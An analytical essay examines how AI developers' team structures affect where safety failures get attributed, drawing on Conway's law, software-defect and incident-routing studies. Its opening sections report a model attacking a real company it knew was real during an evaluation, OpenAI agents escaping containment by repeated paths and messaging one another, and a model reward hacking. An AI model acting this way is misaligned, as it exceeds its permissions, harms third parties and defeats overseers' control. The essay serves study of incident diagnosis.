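# How organizational structure shapes where AI developers locate safety failures

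## Which parts of an AI system can fail, and which teams own them?

An AI system consists of a trained model and the software and hardware around it, including the program that feeds the model its instructions, the application people type into, the computers it runs on, and the setups in which its developer tests it before release. When the system causes harm, the developer has to judge which part failed. This judgement, called an attribution, largely determines what happens next, since retraining a model, closing a network connection and rewriting a test procedure are different jobs. At the large AI developers, different teams, and sometimes different companies, do these jobs. The division of labor may therefore affect the diagnosis as well as the repair, if people tend to find causes in the parts they know best or in the parts that belong to somebody else.

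A case that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026 illustrates the difficulty. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into an invented firm's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test machine was online. The invented firm happened to share its name with a real company's web domain. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching its intended target, found the real company and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. At some point in each run, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it continued the attack.

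The failure can be located in the model, which kept attacking a company it had recognized as real; in the configuration, because a sealed machine would have made the attack impossible; or in the prompt, which contained a false statement and set no limits on where to look. Each explanation is defensible, and each gives the repair to a different group. Accounts differ even on who was responsible for the open connection. Anthropic attributed it to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, the security firm Irregular, while Fortune (2026) a day later called it a misconfiguration by Irregular.

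### The layers

Dividing an AI system into six layers is useful, but the boundaries are chosen for convenience, and developers do not all draw them in the same place.

The model is the trained network. A failure belongs to this layer when the model's own dispositions lead it away from what the developer intended, which researchers call misalignment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a typical example. In February 2026, staff noticed that a model in training had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had no reviewer, and piling up caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy of the model and lost three days of training.

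The harness is the software that gives the model its prompt, tools and permissions and carries out the model's actions. Its failures tend to look mundane. In the Opus 4.7 case, for example, the prompt included nothing about which systems were off limits. The product is the application that customers use, including its settings, its memory of past conversations and the filters that ship with it. If a memory feature carried instructions from one conversation into another where they caused harm, that would be a product failure even if the model followed those instructions exactly as its developer intended.

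Infrastructure means the machines, networks and shared services that the rest of the system runs on. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a flaw in an internal server for software packages that let an agent (a model running with tools) turn an ordinary credential into an administrator's. The evaluation environment is the computers, network and task that a developer uses to test a model. It includes Irregular's online test machine, as well as tasks with no valid solution, which agents tend to respond to by looking for a way around them. Monitoring covers the tools and people that watch the other parts. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards,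 when any damage had already happened.

Faults in configuration, procedure or containment are called operational failures to distinguish them from misalignment. The distinction is useful but can mislead, because some defects come from a mismatch between layers. In the Opus 4.7 case, Anthropic supplied the prompt and Irregular built the environment. The prompt's claim that there was no internet access was false only because the network was open, and that claim was part of what made the open network dangerous. Either side could have removed the contradiction by changing its own part. No team is the obvious owner of such a mismatch, and an investigator who examines one part at a time may find each one reasonable.

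### Several causes, one diagnosis

Lawyers call a condition a but-for cause when the harm would not have happened without it. Most failures have several such causes. Anthropic re-examined its incidents in a later alignment assessment, for which researchers re-ran the models from chosen points in the recorded transcripts. Together, its publications provide enough information for a rough list of the causes in the Opus 4.7 case.

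| Condition | Layer | Grounds for thinking the harm depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| The test machine had an open internet connection | Evaluation environment | Anthropic believes isolation would have prevented all of the incidents |
| The prompt set no limits on which systems to attack | Harness | Anthropic thinks clear limits would likely have kept Claude off the internet |
| The invented firm had a real firm's name | Evaluation environment | The model's reasoning treated the shared name as a sign that the real firm was a permitted target |
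| The model assumed it had permission to attack a company it recognized as real | Model | In re-runs with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead significantly less often |
| No live monitor stopped the runs | Monitoring | Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably catch such behavior |
| The filters of the released product were off | Product | Anthropic found that they would have blocked the attack |

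The rows are not equally well supported. A sealed network would certainly have kept the model away from the real company, but the effect of a better prompt is Anthropic's estimate. If every row is right, the harm required all the conditions together, and removing any one would have prevented it. They all pass the but-for test equally well, so the test can't rank them. An investigator who wants a single cause has to use another criterion, such as which condition was abnormal, which is easiest to change, or which the investigator has the power to change.

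The root cause is the but-for cause at which investigators stop and which they propose to fix. Which cause that is depends partly on the investigation as well as on the failure. Investigators decide they have gone far enough by applying a stopping rule, which they may never state or even notice. The last row of the table shows an example. Switching off the filters was as much a but-for cause as any other, but Anthropic did not treat it as the fault, because the exercise was meant to measure what the model could do without them. Anthropic therefore used a norm about how tests should run to rule out one candidate before weighing any evidence.

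Stopping rules also determine how far back an investigation traces a failure. A model's recklessness, for example, has causes of its own. In its August post, Anthropic hypothesized that the incidents were at least partly related to defective training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns its rewards. By spring 2026 the company was producing these tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and in some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. An alignment researcher could reasonably stop at the model's disposition, the builder of a practice task at the loophole in it, and a manager at the decision to add tasks faster than anyone could check them. If the hypothesis is right, each would have found a real contributor, and each would fix something different. When Anthropic later searched its training for the origin of one model's biased reasoning,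 it found no single root cause.

The but-for test has its own weakness when a system can fail in many ways. If two routes lead out of a test environment, closing one doesn't prevent an escape, so neither route alone is a but-for cause of it. OpenAI ran into a version of this problem. On July 5 and 6, 2026, its staff blocked the paths by which agents had taken over the package server, but on July 8 agents reached the internet through the same server by another path. A diagnosis can identify the path correctly and still miss the more general condition, which in this case was that the agents kept trying and the server had several openings.

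### Who owns the layers in 2026

Several teams work on the model layer. Pretraining staff train the network on large amounts of text. Post-training staff then shape its behavior, largely through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Alignment researchers study the resulting dispositions and try to correct them. Other teams work around the model. Safeguards staff build the filters that block dangerous requests, security staff defend the company's machines, infrastructure staff run those machines, and product staff build the applications. Evaluation staff, in-house or at outside firms, measure what a model can do. This picture is generic, and the public record on who does what at a particular company is thin. It consists mostly of team names mentioned in passing in incident reports and of reporting lines that journalists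 have taken from internal memos.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident names alignment, safety, security and post-training teams. They appear in a passage where the company concedes that agents' behavior does not always fit its existing categories of safety incident and security incident, and announces a protocol for deciding who responds. Two bodies sit above these teams. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different functions, assesses what the most advanced models can do and whether their safeguards are adequate, oversees the company's Preparedness Framework for severe risks, and makes recommendations to the leadership. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation and oversees safety and security practices from outside management. OpenAI stated in the report that its investigation and repairs went through these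 governance processes. Neither body owns a layer of the system, so both depend on what the teams bring to them.

Anthropic's August 2026 post gives more detail about how the model is made. It mentions pretraining, RL and alignment-training staff, separate teams for the quality of training environments and for monitoring, and "environment owners", who build the individual practice tasks and have to fix them. It also mentions safeguards staff, a security team and product teams. A bad habit in a finished model could therefore trace back to any of four or five groups within the model layer.

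The same post describes a company-wide effort to harden Anthropic's defenses, which its security team began in early April 2026. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work, researchers rotated out of pretraining and RL, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic writes that "What this work missed was evaluations", above all those that third parties ran. Its July post supports a simple explanation, that a test range full of fictional targets had looked like a low risk to everyone. The omission could also be read as a sign that the effort followed the company's own perimeter and overlooked the machines just beyond it, but that explanation is less simple and Anthropic does not offer it.

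Google DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan outlined their part of the company in August 2024. By their account, one team did alignment research and tested models for dangerous capabilities, while a separate team, Gemini Safety, did the safety training for the Gemini models current at the time. The outline is more than two years old, and the arrangement may have changed since.

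Outside firms also own some of these parts, and their share differs between the companies. OpenAI itself ran the environment that failed in July 2026, using package software from JFrog. All four Anthropic incidents occurred in environments built by one partner. Since August 2026, Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to running the tests in a sealed environment by default, verifying the seal before each evaluation, writing the limits into the prompt as instructions, and watching the runs live. This gives the partner explicit duties in the harness and monitoring layers as well as in the environment.

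None of this identifies the teams involved in a particular failure. Anthropic's July post does not identify the team that wrote the prompt or the one that should have checked the network. OpenAI identifies the staff who noticed agents leaving messages for one another in late May 2026, weeks before the breach, only as "an internal team". For now, any claim that a given diagnosis reflects the diagnosing team's place in the organization is an inference.

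### Reorganizations since 2024

Ownership of safety work has also moved between teams, most visibly at OpenAI, whose reorganizations the press follows closely. Other developers may seem more stable only because fewer of their memos leak. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, which dissolved their Superalignment team, a group that worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the company created a Safety and Security Committee later that month. Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who left it in September. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* reports that in 2024 the company also moved Aleksander Mądry, who had set up its Preparedness team to evaluate models for catastrophic risks, to another research role. When the policy researcher Miles Brundage left that October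 and the AGI Readiness team ended, part of the work went to the chief economist. Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage did not specify where the remaining staff would go.

In early 2026, OpenAI broke up its seven-person mission alignment team, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's job was to promote the company's mission, and nothing in the account gives it responsibility for how models behave, so this change is less relevant here than the team's name suggests. Later changes are more relevant. The Information reported that Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams in March 2026. In July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety,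 and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. The news came out on July 10, and OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13. Nothing public connects the two events, though Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) relays a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization" at about the time the escapes came to light.

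The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, but it also describes a division by subject. In an August 18 statement included in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

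It is unclear whether such moves help or hurt diagnosis. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* quotes Chen's reason for the July merger, which was to give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. People who work close to a model's training know more about why it behaves as it does, but when it misbehaves, they have to find fault with their own colleagues' work. The Next Web describes a similar tradeoff for Preparedness. Warnings sent to a central team can end up filed and not acted on, but without such a team, there may be nobody with a full overview.

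*Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, an article on the minor site Intelligibberish that summarizes The Information's March report, says that safety went to Chen and security to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If that is right and still held in July, an alert about a model's behavior and an alert about an intrusion would have gone up to different executives, even when the same agent had set off both. The source is weak, and formal reporting lines are a poor guide to who talks to whom in an emergency, but the split could still matter.

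### Two claims to test

The suspicion that organizational structure distorts diagnosis contains two claims. The first is that structure affects what investigators find. If so, giving the same failure and evidence to a different team or company should shift the attribution in a predictable direction. A match between a team's specialty and its diagnoses would not establish this, because companies send cases to the team that seems most likely to be responsible. A security team that mostly finds security faults may simply have received the security cases.

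The second claim is that some organizational structures help teams find causes more accurately than others do. It could be false even if the first is true, since teams might make different errors equally often. It also requires a standard of accuracy. Naming one contributing cause is too low a standard, because in the Opus 4.7 case a team could name any row of the table and probably be right that it contributed. To be accurate, a team must also find the other but-for causes, judge correctly how much the harm depended on each, and choose repairs that prevent the next failure as well as a repeat of the last one.

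## Does software mirror the organization that builds it?

Programmers have long suspected that a company's division of labor shows up in what it builds. They call this Conway's law, after the computer scientist Melvin Conway, who submitted a paper titled "How Do Committees Invent?" to the *Harvard Business Review* in 1967. The journal rejected it because he had not proved his thesis. The trade magazine *Datamation* published it in April 1968, and Fred Brooks later named the law in *The Mythical Man-Month*. If the law holds for AI developers, the layers of their systems partly reflect their org charts, and a fault between two layers will often lie between two teams as well.

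### Conway's argument

Conway reasons that a large system needs many people, so somebody has to divide it provisionally into parts before anyone has designed it. Managers then form groups and assign each part to one of them. After that, people talk much more within their group than outside it.

The argument is that two parts of a system seldom fit together by luck, so if they work together, their designers must have agreed on an interface, which specifies what each part provides and what it expects from the other. Groups that never talked will therefore build parts that don't work together. The connections in the finished system thus copy the organization's communication structure.

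Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, define a technical dependency as a relationship in which a change to one part may require a change to another. Some dependencies are latent, meaning that the designers don't know about them, and these can make a system break down. The mismatch between prompt and network in the Opus 4.7 case fits this description, since opening the network should have meant rewriting the prompt. Conway's theory would predict such a gap between two companies that, by Anthropic's account, had misunderstood each other, although a single case chosen after the fact can't test it.

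Technology can also shape the organization that builds it. At about the same time as Conway, and apparently without knowing of his work, the organization theorist James Thompson argued that companies should group together people whose tasks depend on each other. Researchers now usually speak of mirroring, which means only that the structures of the organization and its technology match. The direction of influence is hard to settle for AI developers too. A company may have a reinforcement learning team simply because reinforcement learning is a distinct technique.

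### Same product, different organization

A good test of mirroring compares the same kind of product built by different organizations. In *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) found five kinds of software that allowed this comparison: personal finance programs, word processors, spreadsheets, operating systems and databases. For each, they compared a product from a scattered open-source community with one from a small, dedicated team, usually inside a company. If mirroring holds, volunteers who rarely meet should produce software whose parts depend less on one another than those of the dedicated team's product.

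To measure this, the researchers recorded a dependency whenever a function in one source file called a function in another. They entered the dependencies in a square matrix *M*, with a 1 wherever the file in that row calls the file in that column. *M*² gives the connections that take two steps, *M*³ gives those that take three, and so on. The sum *V* = *I* + *M* + *M*² + *M*³ + … therefore covers direct and indirect dependencies of every length, and it includes the identity matrix *I* because each file depends on itself. The propagation cost is the share of cells in *V* that are not zero, which is the percentage of the system that a change to one file could affect, on average.

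Their worked example has six files. A calls B and C, B calls D, C calls E, and E calls F. There are only five direct dependencies, but a change to F can affect A through E and C. Of the 36 cells in *V*, 15 are filled, which gives a propagation cost of 42%.

The open-source product had the lower propagation cost in all five pairs. In personal finance, the figure was 7.7% for GnuCash and 47.1% for the commercial MyBooks, about six times as high. The ratio was smallest for spreadsheets, where the figure was 23.6% for the open-source Gnumeric and 54.3% for StarCalc. If neither kind of organization tended to produce more modular software, the open-source product would have the lower figure in all five pairs about 3% of the time.

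Although Gnumeric was open-source software, its high figure supports mirroring because it was in effect the work of a small team. MacCormack and colleagues found that one person had made almost 40% of its changes and four people about 70%. But it is hard to tell cause from effect, since a tangled design may have driven other contributors away. More generally, volunteers may pick projects that are already modular because they can understand them well enough to join. The researchers acknowledge that their data fit this explanation as well as Conway's.

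The study is also limited as a guide to diagnosis because it compares how tightly coupled the organizations and products are overall, without checking whether the boundaries between modules match those between teams. One of its side observations may be more useful. The commercial managers the researchers worked with almost always believed their designs were highly modular, but the diagrams on their whiteboards rarely matched the connections in the code. Anyone who relied on those diagrams to investigate a failure would look in too few places.

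### How general is mirroring?

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies, 68 of which examined whether technical dependencies match organizational ties, such as regular communication, a shared location or a common employer. Whether they matched depended on the kind of organization.

| What the studies examined | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 0 | 0 |
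| Work within a firm | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| How firms manage knowledge | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Open collaborative projects | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Across the first five rows, 70% of the studies found clear mirroring and only 8% found none. But three of the four studies that found none were about software, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the overall figure to AI developers.

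The last row, which shows open-source communities failing to mirror, is compatible with the result for the matched products. An open-source product can be highly modular even when its core developers work on many modules at once, or when strangers come together briefly to work on connected parts. Colfer and Baldwin suggest that digital tools let such people coordinate without the usual ties. Staff at AI companies also share code and chat channels, so their teams may match their systems less closely than a car manufacturer's teams do.

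The other 74 studies examined whether mirroring helps organizations perform well. Among the 64 that dealt with firms, mirrored organizations did well in 21 cases and badly in six, while organizations without mirroring did well in 13 and badly in ten. In those last ten cases, the firms had divided the work before they understood how the parts depended on each other, which Colfer and Baldwin call premature modularization.

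In five of the badly performing mirrored cases, the organization instead fitted an existing design so well that it missed changes involving several parts of the design at once. Established makers of photolithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto chips, struggled to see the advantages of a new way of linking familiar components. In aviation, relying on working relationships from an older design led to two aircraft fleets being grounded.

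In their review, Colfer and Baldwin suggest partial mirroring as a solution, in which teams keep to their own tasks but deliberately learn about the parts that others build. The firms did well in all 20 studies that observed this strategy, but Colfer and Baldwin attribute that uniform result to researchers' habit of studying successful companies. They also support the strategy by arguing that when a technology changes quickly, its parts depend on each other in ways that designers haven't yet discovered, and people who know only their own part are badly placed to discover them. AI seems to fit this description as well as any industry. The firms succeeded at making products, though, which doesn't show that broad knowledge also improves the diagnosis of failures.

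### Organization and defects

Evidence about failures comes mainly from large software projects. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tried to predict which components of Microsoft's Windows Vista would fail in the six months after release. They had data on 3,404 binaries (compiled program files) built from more than 50 million lines of code.

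For each binary, the researchers calculated eight organizational measures. Three counted the engineers who had worked on the binary, those who had since left the company, and the edits. Another was the lowest level in the hierarchy at which a single manager's people had made more than 75% of the edits. The remaining four measured how concentrated the work was, for example the share of edits from the owning organization and the number of organizations that had each contributed more than a tenth of the edits. A statistical model then combined the measures into a probability of failure.

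The researchers built similar models from measures of the code itself. In the table, precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
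| Dependencies between components | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code that tests exercised | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organizational model also predicted well when Nagappan and colleagues fitted it to two thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest, in 50 random splits. Both this model and the one based on code changes include the number of edits, which reflects the code as much as the organization, so the organizational model's lead is less striking than it looks. Good prediction also doesn't establish that scattered ownership causes failures, because a component's difficulty may both make it break often and draw in engineers from all over the company.

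A second line of work studies socio-technical congruence, the extent to which people who need to coordinate actually do. In *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, Cataldo and Herbsleb computed it from two tables. The first (*TA*) recorded which developers had changed which files, and the second (*TD*) recorded how often each pair of files had changed together in the past. The product *TA* × *TD* × *TA*ᵀ is a table with developers as both rows and columns, in which a filled cell means that two people's work was interdependent. Congruence is the fraction of those cells for which the pair also had some means of coordinating, such as being on the same team. If 20 pairs of developers needed to coordinate and 15 of them shared a team, congruence by team would be 0.75.

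They applied the measure to a data storage system with 114 developers and a car-electronics system with 380. In both, files had fewer defects when the developers who needed to coordinate were on the same team. Going from the lowest observed congruence to the highest lowered the estimated probability of a defect by 18.6% in the storage project and 7.6% in the automotive one, which are modest effects for a comparison between extremes. More than half of the new needs for coordination across teams arose between people whose work had not been connected the month before, so an org chart that suited the system at the start gradually became a worse match.

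Other results are mixed. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Socio-Technical Congruence* (Betz, Moss and colleagues) examined 76 papers that cite Conway and found only 15 with evidence for or against the law, more of it for than against. In an earlier study by Cataldo, developers finished change requests 32% faster when their coordination matched their needs. But in a project with 151 developers, greater congruence was associated with more success in continuous builds and less in integration builds. *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (2021), a later longitudinal study, suggests that whether projects obeyed Conway's law made no observable difference. It seems that organization is often related to software quality, but that the effect varies a good deal and nobody has cleanly separated it from the difficulty of the work.

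### From design to diagnosis

None of these studies asked whether investigators identify the right cause, and their data depend on the investigators' judgment. Cataldo and Herbsleb counted a file as defective if developers had changed it while fixing a defect. If engineers tend to make repairs in the files they know best, the data will show defects in those files, even when the problem began elsewhere.

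If the records are accurate and faults do gather where teams fail to talk, even an unbiased investigator would report faults in a pattern that follows the org chart. The same pattern would appear if investigators were merely blaming whichever team came to mind, so mirroring makes bias harder to detect. This is another reason to give the same failure to different investigators, or to check the first diagnosis against a later and better one, as studies of misrouted bugs and incidents can sometimes do.

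It isn't obvious how mirroring should affect diagnosis. A team that owns a whole module knows it well and should find faults inside it quickly. The same team may be slow to suspect a latent dependency on another team's module, particularly if it is hard to tell who owns that module. Work at Lucent Technologies, a telephone equipment maker, gives some idea of how hard finding the right person can be. Herbsleb's *Building a Socio-Technical Theory of Coordination* recounts that tasks involving more than one site took about 2.5 times as long there as single-site tasks. Distance had no direct effect in the statistical model. Multi-site tasks involved more people, and more people meant more delay, possibly because the first person to receive the work was often the wrong one. These results are evidence of delay, though, and a delayed diagnosis can still be correct.

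### The trained model

Most layers of an AI system are ordinary software, and there is no special reason to doubt that harnesses, products and monitoring tools mirror their builders about as much as other software does. The model is different because its behavior comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment staff all work on the same weights in turn, and each round of training can alter what earlier rounds produced. No set of weights belongs to the alignment team in the way that a source file belongs to a programmer. Even where researchers can link part of a network to a particular concept, that link developed during training and was not assigned by a manager.

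The central step in Conway's argument, that designers must agree on an interface for their parts to work together, therefore does not apply to two teams that contribute training tasks to the same model. The training process will combine their contributions whether or not the teams have spoken, and the result will usually run. A change to any one contribution could in principle affect any behavior, so the propagation cost, as the matched-products study uses the term, would be close to 100%. This is only an analogy, because a model's weights contain no function calls to count.

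The material that goes into training does have owners, such as the people who build Anthropic's practice tasks, so some trace of the organization might survive in the model. If one group trains a model on coding tasks and another trains it on conversation, and the two groups reward different standards of honesty, the model could end up more candid in one setting than in the other. This would be a kind of mirroring, but it is speculation, and it would be much harder to detect than a boundary between two files.

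Failures are much harder to attribute in a model than in conventional software. When a conventional component fails, an investigator can use its ownership record to find whom to ask, but a model's weights don show which of the groups that trained it contributed the behavior. Dividing the training work among teams may even be premature modularization, if each team treats its contribution as separate when training mixes them.

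## Do team boundaries change how engineers diagnose faults?

A model's weights don't record who contributed a behavior, so a developer needs another way to decide who should investigate a failure. The division of labor can affect a diagnosis at five points: who notices a signal, which team receives it, what evidence that team can read, when it stops looking, and which fix it chooses from those it has the power to make.

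Organizational structure can delay a diagnosis, so that investigators find the right cause late, or bias it, so that they settle on a wrong or partial cause that depends on who they are. Most of the research is about delay because companies log times and transfers between teams. Bias is harder to detect because doing so requires learning the true cause from a source other than the team under suspicion.

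### Who sees the signal

Automatic alarms catch most failures of generative AI services, but they miss a larger share than they do in other cloud services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024, including those in its service offering OpenAI's GPT models. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Some of the gap arose because 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview. But Microsoft had also adapted many of the AI services' monitors from other kinds of cloud service. One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. It can't detect a fluent but wrong answer, and it was often users who reported invalid output.

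Automatic alarms reflect the existing division of labor. A ticket typically has the failing service's name in its title, so it goes straight to the team that runs that service. A complaint about strange answers has no obvious team to go to. This gap affects which failures get diagnosed at all, though it isn't itself a misdiagnosis.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a more serious version in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after the rubber seals in a booster joint failed. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had seen hot gas damage the seals on earlier flights and repeatedly judged the risk acceptable. Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy for the way an organization's division of labor, hierarchy and reporting rules keep people from knowing what their colleagues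 know, even when nobody is hiding anything. Before each launch, engineering findings passed up through several levels of review and got shorter at each one. After severe seal damage in 1985, Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it flight by flight. The senior officials who approved the launches later said they had not known about the constraint. NASA's safety staff relied on information from the engineers whose work they were supposed to check.

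The wrong judgment about the Challenger seals lasted for years, which makes it a bias and not just a delay. Blocked information explains only part of it. The engineers closest to the seals had most of the data and still accepted the risk, which Vaughan attributes to a gradual shift in what they regarded as normal. Structural secrecy helps explain why nobody above them corrected the mistake. Vaughan's account is a historical reconstruction of one case, so it can't be used to estimate how often structure has this effect.

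### Which team gets the report

Researchers have studied incident routing, the decision about which team investigates, more closely than any of the other points. In *Not My Bug!* (2011), Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues examined why engineers reassigned bug reports for Windows Vista, the operating system in the Microsoft study described earlier. They combined the full database of reports with personnel records, read 50 reports that had been reassigned more than five times, and sent a survey to 1,773 employees with a lot of experience of Vista bugs, 358 of whom replied.

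The typical report changed hands twice. Engineers most commonly passed a report on while looking for the root cause. A fault that originates several layers down, for instance, often appears in the user interface. They also passed reports on while working out who owned a component, deciphering a badly written report, arguing about where to make the fix, or evening out workloads. Engineers changed the component named in 35% of the reports that were transferred, compared with 13% of those that weren't. Many transfers therefore coincided with a change of mind about where the fault was.

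When the person who opened a bug report and the first person to receive it had the same manager, the odds of more than five transfers were about 40% lower, with the other measured factors held constant. Guo and colleagues attribute this to easier communication within a team. Bugs reported to a teammate may also be easier because they usually involve a component both people know.

Most of these transfers seem to be useful. In a follow-up survey, 118 employees judged on average that only 17.6% of transfers did harm. If the first recipient passed a report to a colleague and got it straight back, engineers were 16% more likely than average to fix the bug, probably because the report came back with better information. Fixes were less likely when a report went back and forth at the end, and respondents said that by then people were often arguing about whether to fix the bug at all. Transfers also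 happen without formal departments, partly because it is hard to find the person with the relevant knowledge. *Improving Bug Triage with Bug Tossing Graphs* covers 450,000 reports from the open-source projects Eclipse and Mozilla, where developers had passed on between 37% and 44% of bugs at least once.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems*, Chen, He and colleagues (2019) counted how often incidents were transferred between teams in 20 live Microsoft services. The share of incidents transferred at least once ranged from 4.11% to 91.58%, and was above 40% in five services.

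Their best-known result is less reliable. They report that reassignment multiplied the time an incident took to reach the right team by 10.16 on average. But in each of the 20 systems, the multiple equals 100 divided by the percentage of incidents reassigned, apart from rounding. The system where 4.11% of incidents were reassigned has a multiple of 24.32, and the one where 91.58% were reassigned has a multiple of 1.09. Real delays would be unlikely to match the reassignment rate so exactly. The researchers would get this pattern if they divided the average routing time of reassigned incidents by the average for all incidents and counted correctly assigned incidents as taking no time. In that case, the multiple measures only how rare reassignment was, not how much it delayed incidents.

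Gao, Yaseen and colleagues (2020) offer a better measurement in *Scouts*, using nine months of logs on incidents involving the team that runs the physical network of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Incidents that went to the wrong team took about ten times as long to resolve, on average, as those that went directly to the right one. They acknowledge that this comparison exaggerates the effect of routing, because hard problems are both easier to misroute and slower to solve. They therefore studied 200 rerouted incidents in depth. In 122 of them, at least one team had joined the investigation unnecessarily because the failing service depended on that team's component, which made the team a reasonable suspect.

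In one example, customers lost their connection to a network address. Support staff noticed that the load-balancing team had just installed an update nearby, so they sent the incident to that team, which found its machines healthy. The next team, responsible for networking on the servers, also found nothing wrong. The incident then went to the physical network team, which quickly found that a switch had reloaded and triggered a known bug. The support staff's guess was sensible and the search ended at the right cause, so the diagnosis was delayed but not biased.

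Gao and colleagues also surveyed 27 network operators, and their answers look more like evidence of bias. Seventeen said that other people wrongly blamed the network for more than 60% of incidents. Twenty said that when the network was at fault, people first suspected something else less than 20% of the time. But these network staff were estimating how often they were wrongly blamed. The closest figure from the Azure logs is lower. On a typical day, 35% of the incidents that involved the physical network team had a cause elsewhere.

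All these studies can count a routing error only if somebody later corrected it, which is an important limitation when looking for bias. If the wrong team accepts an incident, finds a plausible cause and closes the ticket, the log records a success. Chen, Yan and colleagues report that 90.7% of alarms from automatic monitors went to the correct team at the first attempt, but that figure could include such uncorrected errors. The final record isn't always right either. When Gao and colleagues checked apparent mistakes by their routing software, they found that in some cases the team listed as responsible had closed the incident but wasn't the one that found the cause.

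The benefit of correct routing also depends on an incident's severity. According to Gao and colleagues, perfect routing would shorten medium-severity incidents by 47.4% but the most severe ones by only 0.15%, because every team joins those from the start. For an AI developer, this suggests that routing matters more in the weeks before a breach becomes public than it does afterward. In those weeks, the only sign may be an odd transcript, and one team has to decide whether to pass it on.

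### What evidence the team can read

Sending a report to the right people doesn't help much if they can't see what happened. *TSGuard* (Yang, Deng et al., 2025) studied about 1,300 incidents on Azure clusters of GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. The clusters' users can't control the hardware and know little about the layers beneath their programs. The provider's engineers know those layers but have restricted access to the users' task settings. Each side has evidence the other needs, and the median incident took 52.5 hours to bring under control.

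In one case, a training job reported a GPU error. Restarting the machine cleared the error for a while, as it might with faulty hardware, but the error came back when training resumed. The cause was a mismatch between the driver version in the package that held the training program and the version on the virtual machine. Someone checking only the package or only the machine could have found nothing wrong. The false claim about internet access in the Opus 4.7 case was a similar defect, and there too a different company held each half of the contradiction.

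Users also described the same problem in very different ways. Yang and colleagues took ten incidents from each of several categories of cause and found, on average, about five to eight clearly distinct descriptions per group. The wording could easily mislead an engineer who matches a new complaint to past ones.

These findings show that access is uneven and that this slows the work. They don't show whether it biases people's diagnoses in a predictable direction, because the researchers did not record what users and the provider each believed before the answer was known. Users might blame the hardware they can't see, but they might just as easily blame their own code, which is the only thing they can inspect.

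### Where the search stops

Investigators look for the kinds of cause they have learned to expect. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals and the accident model behind each one. All eight used what the paper calls complex linear models, in which several factors, generally human, technical, organizational or informational, combine along chains of cause and effect that end in the accident. Investigators who follow such a manual find causes that fit its model, and those causes then tend to become the list of things to fix. According to an article published by IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, the models behind investigation methods are rarely visible to the people using them. Even a major accident may not change a model because, as Reiman and Rollenhagen point out, people can explain the event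 in hindsight to fit what they already believed.

The evidence for this claim about bias is indirect. Lundberg and colleagues compared manuals, but they did not have groups with different manuals investigate the same accident, so the study can't show how much the findings would have differed.

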